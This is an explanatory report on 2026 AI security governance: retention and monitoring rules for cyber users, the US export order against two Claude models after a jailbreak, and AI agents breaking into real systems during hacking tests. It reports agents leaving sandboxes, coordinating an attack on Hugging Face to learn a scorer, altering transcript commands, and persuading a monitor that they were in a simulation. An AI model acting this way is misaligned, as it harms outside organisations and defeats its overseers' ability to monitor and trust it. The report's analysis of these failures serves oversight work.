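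One such limit now applies to GPT-6 Cyber. Customers with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's counterpart to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores the content, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can then restrict the account without reading the content.

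This deals with the dishonest testing firm better than Anthropic's announced design does, because the developer hears about the problem too. The weakness is that OpenAI has to act on a label such as "exploit development, high severity", which could describe an authorised test or a real attack. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant content, so an honest tester might have to reveal a client's secrets to get the account back.

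OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, in one of two ways, after telling them in writing. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff may review only if the law requires it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged.

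| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read a flagged session |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google on their platforms | Approved Anthropic reviewers, but not on Bedrock |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, default logs | With OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI's staff |
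| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Without a special arrangement, an approved security user at either OpenAI or Anthropic should expect the developer to store their sessions for about a month. The companies' publicity suggests a larger difference between their default rules, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's zero-retention plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The clearer difference is that OpenAI's approved users can already combine zero data retention with automated monitoring, while most of Anthropic's are still waiting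 for that option.

### A store of unpatched flaws

Security teams have better reasons than most customers to worry about stored prompts. When the two-person firm tests a hospital's patient portal, its sessions might contain the portal's source code, a working password, a description of an unpatched flaw and an exploit for it. Anyone who stole those records would know which hospital to attack and would not need to find the flaw or write the exploit.

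An investigator needs the exploit and the target's name to establish what happened and whom to warn, but these details would also be the most useful to a thief, so neither developer can avoid the risk of theft by being more selective about what it stores. Sessions that classifiers flag are also more likely than average to contain working attacks, and Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. Maintainers will often have released a fix long before then, but some users will not have installed it. Deleting a session once a reviewer has cleared it would reduce the risk with little effect on later investigations.

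Anthropic's controls on its reviewers make casual snooping harder, and eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. But outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor, which shows that controls on staff are not enough. Nobody has reported a theft of stored prompts in that case.

Courts can also demand stored data. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that in 2025, during the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. A testing firm that promises to delete a client's material after 30 days should therefore check that it can keep the promise.

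Storing records with the customer removes some of this risk. A break-in at Anthropic or OpenAI would no longer expose every customer's records at once, and a customer could store them as carefully as its own source code. But an intruder inside the customer's network might find them. The monitoring software also has to read the content to analyse it, even if no employee can. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, a promise that staff cannot see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot. The article also notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a case against the developer.

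Keeping usage records seems worth the risk for users with the most permissive access, because the filters no longer stop much and the records are the main way to discover an attack. The case is weaker for a developer checking his own code with ordinary safeguards in place.

### Records that outsiders cannot check

The developer can read the stored sessions, though in some arrangements only the customer can. An audit trail that independent outsiders could check would be more demanding. It would let them confirm that the records are complete, that reviewers opened only what they were entitled to open, and that the company acted on what the reviewers found.

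The public has no such trail for either company's monitoring of its users. The DeepLearning.AI article, written soon after OpenAI's August announcement, found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. The paper should help experts judge the design, but it cannot show whether the system works as described.

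Anthropic has part of what an audit would need. It says its log of reviewers' access is tamper-proof, and eligible customers can add audit logs that show access to their data. These logs could help a bank check whether someone at Anthropic had opened its sessions, but they would not help a hospital find out whether an Anthropic customer had attacked it, because the hospital has no right to see that customer's records. The public hashes for Anthropic's open-source findings would not help the hospital either, since they cover flaws found by Anthropic's own models and not customers' activity.

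An outside auditor could examine a sample of flagged sessions under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals. Anthropic planned a similar independent review by the evaluation organisation METR after its own models broke into real systems. For misuse by customers, the most useful figures would be the number of flags, the share that reviewers confirmed and the typical time between an attacker's first harmful request and the ban. Anthropic did not publish that last figure even for GTG-1002.

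## The June 2026 export control directive against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly decided for themselves who could use their models and under what safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

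### The shutdown and the return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A week before the release, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government on releasing advanced models.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users could jailbreak the new models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information out of Fable 5. It is unclear whether they tested the model on their own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

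Officials spent much of Friday on the phone with Anthropic, and the two sides disagree about what happened. David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source said the company never refused to fix anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

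Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order by lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it worldwide, the day after Commerce withdrew the controls on both models.

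The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick did not define a breach, and the letter provides for no hearing or appeal.

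The government has published little about its reasons. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews, Lutnick warned in his first letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. He gave no facts to support this. Most of the rest of the account comes from Sacks and unnamed officials, who called the controls a last resort and accused Anthropic of recklessness. One told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

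Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Officials could reasonably change their minds when Amazon brought new evidence, but the charge of recklessness is harder to support if they had agreed to the launch. Anthropic also said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely.

Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites unnamed sources who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as the model Amazon had jailbroken, but nobody has published evidence for it. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

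### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without a public rule or a hearing. He relied on a regulation covering goods and technology at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of listed countries, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

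Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen in its California office, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick applied this idea to people who were only using a model over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating use of the model as a deemed export is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user only sends prompts and gets answers, without seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to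 give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

The government could plausibly reply that wide access might eventually transfer part of the technology, because someone can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. It could also argue, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. An exploit seems more likely to qualify than most answers. But Lutnick's order covered every answer to every foreigner, including help with a school essay, and did not identify any controlled items.

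The reference to military intelligence in China and Russia also does not obviously support a ban on users in Canada. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. If so, the department's claim that it can regulate the mere use of a model remains untested.

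Four House members from both parties had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

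### From a nationality rule to a worldwide shutdown

The order allowed Anthropic to go on serving Americans. In practice the company could not tell who they were.

Suppose a bank in Chicago has connected Fable 5 to the tool its programmers use. Anthropic sees requests from the bank's API key, but not that one of the programmers is an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa, whom the order bars from the model. Her internet address and the bank's billing details would both place her in Chicago. Because the definition of a foreign person leaves out lawful permanent residents, Anthropic would have needed to know people's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

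The identity checks that developers run on security users would not have established those users' citizenship. One member of OpenAI's programme needed only a driver's licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship. Mistakes could also have led to criminal and civil penalties, which Lutnick threatened, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

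With more time, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for some partners, since there were few of them and it could have asked each to keep its foreign staff off the model. That was hardly possible on a Friday evening, and the order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, perhaps including people who worked on the safeguards. The exemption of 26 June solved the problem for selected organisations by letting their foreign employees use the model again.

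A nationality rule was also a poor fit for the danger officials described, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Officials may have chosen the rule because export law, which deals with foreigners' access, was the quickest tool they had. As Spencer Fane observes, AI governance in the United States has no clear regulatory home.

### Defenders abroad

Glasswing's partners abroad lost Mythos 5 without notice, some only ten days after joining. Anthropic's other models kept working, so partners who still had access to Mythos Preview could presumably go back to it.

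American organisations on the government's list were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the rest of Glasswing, including its international partners. A one-line update the next day said that access to both models was restored, but did not specify whether this included every partner abroad.

Many more people used Fable 5. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Its users lost a strong general model, but the loss was smaller for security work because Fable 5's filters already sent many security requests to the older Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

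Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unfixed during the shutdown, but the damage to trust is easier to see. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that they should not depend on tools that another government can turn off. A security team that relies on one American model for scanning and patching needs a second model that it has already tested, and that second model may well be an open-weight one that nobody monitors.

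### How serious was the bypass?

A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of blocked request past a model's safeguards. For example, the model might look for security flaws when asked to tidy up some code, but still refuse to write malware. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, so someone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic adds a milder category of jailbreak and put Amazon's technique in it. Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak in this category unlocks only those requests, so it is unlikely to do harm.

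Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company called the flaws minor and already known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

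Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June, and the number later passed 100. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarises their argument that the restricted models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that the controls took tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

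The retest is strong evidence that these particular flaws were easy, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also work on harder flaws. A better test would give Fable 5 a set of flaws that only Mythos 5 can exploit and measure how often it succeeds with and without the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account describes no such test.

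Fox Business reported a much more serious problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. If that were right, there would probably be at least some examples that weaker models could not reproduce, but none has become public. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government, so outsiders have to choose between Anthropic's account and that of officials who have not shown their evidence. Anthropic's account is more detailed and probably closer to the truth.

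The eventual fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for so long.

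### When should a jailbreak lead to a recall?

There is a good case for a short precautionary halt. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The company had released Fable 5 only a week after writing that no developer yet had strong enough safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks argued a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

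Caution also makes sense at first because waiting can do more lasting harm than halting the model. Attackers keep any exploits they make through a broad bypass, even after the developer closes it, whereas a halt over a trivial bypass sends customers back to the previous model for a while, when the new one is only three days old. Nobody could know on the first day how far the technique would reach, and Anthropic, which had just filed to list its shares, had a strong commercial reason to judge it minor. Amazon's warning was hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint, because Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing.

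Anthropic mainly objects that nobody can build safeguards that withstand every jailbreak, so no developer could keep a new model on sale if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. The company instead relies on several layers of protection, including monitoring the sessions it stores for 30 days, to make broad jailbreaks difficult and to catch those that succeed. It also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

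Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different stages. The case for caution supports a pause of a few days while testers find out what the bypass can do, but it weakens each day after that, and Anthropic had already checked the reported abilities against GPT-5.5 by the first evening. The case also applies mainly to Fable 5. Mythos 5's users were vetted and already had most of the abilities the bypass was supposed to unlock, so taking the model away from them did little to address it.

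Whether a longer recall is justified depends mostly on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do. A technique that only finds flaws any free model can find doesn't justify one, however embarrassing it is. A universal jailbreak of a Mythos-class model probably does, unless the developer can fix it within hours. If a narrow bypass produces one kind of dangerous exploit that other models can't, the developer could send all requests of that kind to an older model until the bypass is fixed, and leave the rest of the service running.

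Anthropic has started drafting a scale for such decisions with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

These are sensible things to measure, but the June proposal doesn't state what score should lead to a recall. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful standard would require action much earlier, when testers first show that such an attack is possible.

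### What the law requires and what developers have agreed to

On 26 June, the day Commerce restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for the limited release. The model had scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal cyberattack benchmark. OpenAI told the government which customers were taking part and described the restriction as a short-term step, in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's general models.

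The executive order of 2 June contemplates government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the order covers. By then, Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. In its 30 June announcement, it promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and prompt reports of significant jailbreaks.

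The government's role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier, also appears to rest on an agreement, because Anthropic presents it as a term of its own programme.

| Arrangement | Basis | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement of 12 June | Export control law, as Commerce reads it | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Agreement | Commerce may bring the licence requirement back |
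| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request | No stated penalty |
| Pre-release testing | Agreement, under a voluntary executive order | No stated penalty |
| Joint review of Specialized Access | Apparently agreement | No stated penalty |

Developers are less free to refuse the voluntary arrangements than it appears, because they now know that Commerce has taken a competitor's models offline within days of their release. An administration official told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release, which is hard to reconcile with the executive order. When Fable 5 became available again, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

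Pre-release testing is still worthwhile. Government testers have less reason than the developer to pass a weak safeguard, and finding a bypass before launch is much less disruptive than recalling a model that people already use. But Fable 5 went through such testing, and the government still halted it three days after launch. Testers and developers would need to agree beforehand on which findings block a release and which only require a better filter.

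It has also become harder for outsiders to check the government's judgement. According to *Policy Pulse*, after the June order the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations and moved model assessment into a classified process run by the National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute still publishes detailed results. A hospital deciding whether to depend on an American model can read those results, but it cannot see which tests the US government used to approve the model or might later use to withdraw it.

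## Security tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The developers were measuring how well their own models could hack when their agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) attacked real systems outside the test. No customer misuse was involved. In September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had also broken into one of its websites during a test in which the agent's task was only to research medical spending.

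A developer needs hacking tests to decide which safeguards a model should have. During the tests, it switches off the filters that customers get so that it measures only the model. With the filters off, the main protection for everyone else is the test environment and the people watching it.

| Case (2026) | Break-in | Developer finds it | Developer tells the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
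| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | By September | September |
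| Google and three companies | May | Not known | Not known | By September |

Few details of the Google case are public. A Ukrainian news item on the Australian breach, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports in one paragraph that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test, and calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's incident happened earlier, in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

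### Agents without an account to suspend

The terms that OpenAI's vetted customers sign did not cover its own agents. Stopping the agents depended on the judgement of OpenAI's staff, who had several chances to do so.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a team noticed around 26 May that an agent was reaching the internet against the rules and exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, reported the flaw to its maker and put a rebuilt version into service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

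Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Staff had seen several of them, so more alarms alone might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI also now promises to settle who can stop a test, so this may have been unclear at the time.

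The safeguards in customer products might well have prevented these incidents. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Both companies ran these checks themselves, after the incidents. A developer can't leave the filters on when testing what the model can do without them, but it can run a monitor that stops a test only when the model goes beyond the permitted targets. This should not distort the results of the other runs.

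AI providers' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with AI, providers' filters could not distinguish incident responders from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the logs, including stolen credentials, inside the company. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but a company under attack has no time to apply for such a programme.

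### The contractor in the middle

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access. But the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed until late July.

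Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic and its contractor could both have checked the connections beforehand and read the test records more thoroughly. Anthropic decided to handle the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That seems right, since it chose the contractor and supplied a model without the usual filters.

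A tester in this position has access to something more dangerous than most vetted customers get. Yet according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security work that the company began in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

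Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.
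- State which targets and actions the exercise permits, phrased as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond what the exercise permits.

The rule about phrasing comes from these incidents. If somebody has left a connection open, "you do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise, while "you should not access the internet" still makes sense. In September, Anthropic described its conditions for partners as requirements, but its August post does not explain how it will check compliance. Irregular would presumably have said in good faith that its tests were offline.

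Better supervision of contractors would not have prevented the other well-documented cases, because OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests in its own environment and the Medicare agent was also part of an internal evaluation. Using a reputable tester is not enough either. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

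The evaluation organisation METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March, though the key gave access only to public models. An initial scan of METR's own tests found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone.

### How the victims found out

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and a companion post. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later and said it had informed the police, but it didn't know who was responsible.

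On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. Two days later, an alert that seemed unrelated led to the investigation that linked the agents to the attack.

Anthropic's three victims had much less warning. The two it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, which began in April. One of the three was a security company, but Anthropic does not say whether it was one of those two. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

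The Medicare case took the longest to disclose. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 of those days. It found the incident while reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs, so some of that delay is understandable.

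The remaining 30 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthropic took three days for the same step, and OpenAI took less than one in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. That would have let Services Australia fix the flaw sooner and look for other intruders while its logs were more recent.

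Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened to the warning. OpenAI's warning email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

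OpenAI's email should have gone to someone senior who was expecting it, because OpenAI was reporting that its own software had already used the flaw to read files on a government server. The mailbox it chose was right for an ordinary flaw report. Coordinated disclosure works through such addresses, and a wait of a day or two is normal.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the choice of mailbox. He also ordered the inquiry to examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent had opened public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records, and the portal holds only aggregate statistics.

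### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Investigators needed records from both companies to trace the attack. Hugging Face's logs contained about 17,600 events, enough to show what the intruder had done but not where it came from. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If either company had kept poor records, they might never have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

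OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and to about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the models' written reasoning.

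The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Because the messages were in order, they could trace how one agent's request became a joint project and then the break-in. The agents' reasoning in the transcripts showed that some recognised the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The investigators could not have learned either of these things from Hugging Face's logs.

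The visits improved the evidence. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Even so, their report leaves several matters open:

- **Completeness.** The data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable.
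- **Altered records.** Agents had made some commands in the transcripts look like different ones, in small ways, in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report reconciles them.
- **What the agents were after.** OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. If that is correct, hiding the answers better would not remove the reason for such an attack.
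- **OpenAI's own conduct.** The investigators did not examine the missed warnings, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, and did not see its report before publication.

The last gap is the most serious for judging the arrangements around the model, because nearly everything outsiders know about the decisions in June and early July comes from OpenAI. The company has published facts that embarrass it, but it also chose which facts to publish.

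OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the visit. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their editing. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

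A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought OpenAI deserved little credit on such terms. The commenter argued that the law should require investigations of serious incidents, with the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. METR also wants more than it got, including running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

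### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and locked away the research model that had carried out most of the attack. It blocked or restricted its test environments' internet access. It also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

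The alarm of 27 June reached a person, who let the test continue, so a new rule may matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule will be disruptive if the monitor raises many false alarms, and staff may then be tempted to dismiss alerts too quickly.

OpenAI also applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra, the model it later released in stages, and to all other cyber work. When it announced this, much of the Astra work was still on hold until staff could move it to the new environments.

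Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal tests. Both had resumed by 31 August. A classifier now monitors for models trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

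Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 test runs. It missed some runs with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident only while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is a good reason to invite outside reviewers, since preparing for the review exposed a mistake before the reviewers had read anything.

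Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, because the models' reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September it thought that this reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, so a sealed environment is still needed.

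Monitoring has a similar limit. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, but a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

METR signed an agreement to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms look much better than those at OpenAI, which allowed six days. No report on the incidents seems to have appeared by early December.

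Anthropic has also promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company continuously and so would not have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong. It is unclear whether any have started. METR reviewed how fast Anthropic's research is progressing from 12 August to 29 October, but in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the promise.

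For its review, METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish defended the removal as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster. The review suggests that an evaluator embedded on the same terms could warn Anthropic about a dangerous test, and perhaps tell the public that something was wrong, but could not show why.

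### What the law required

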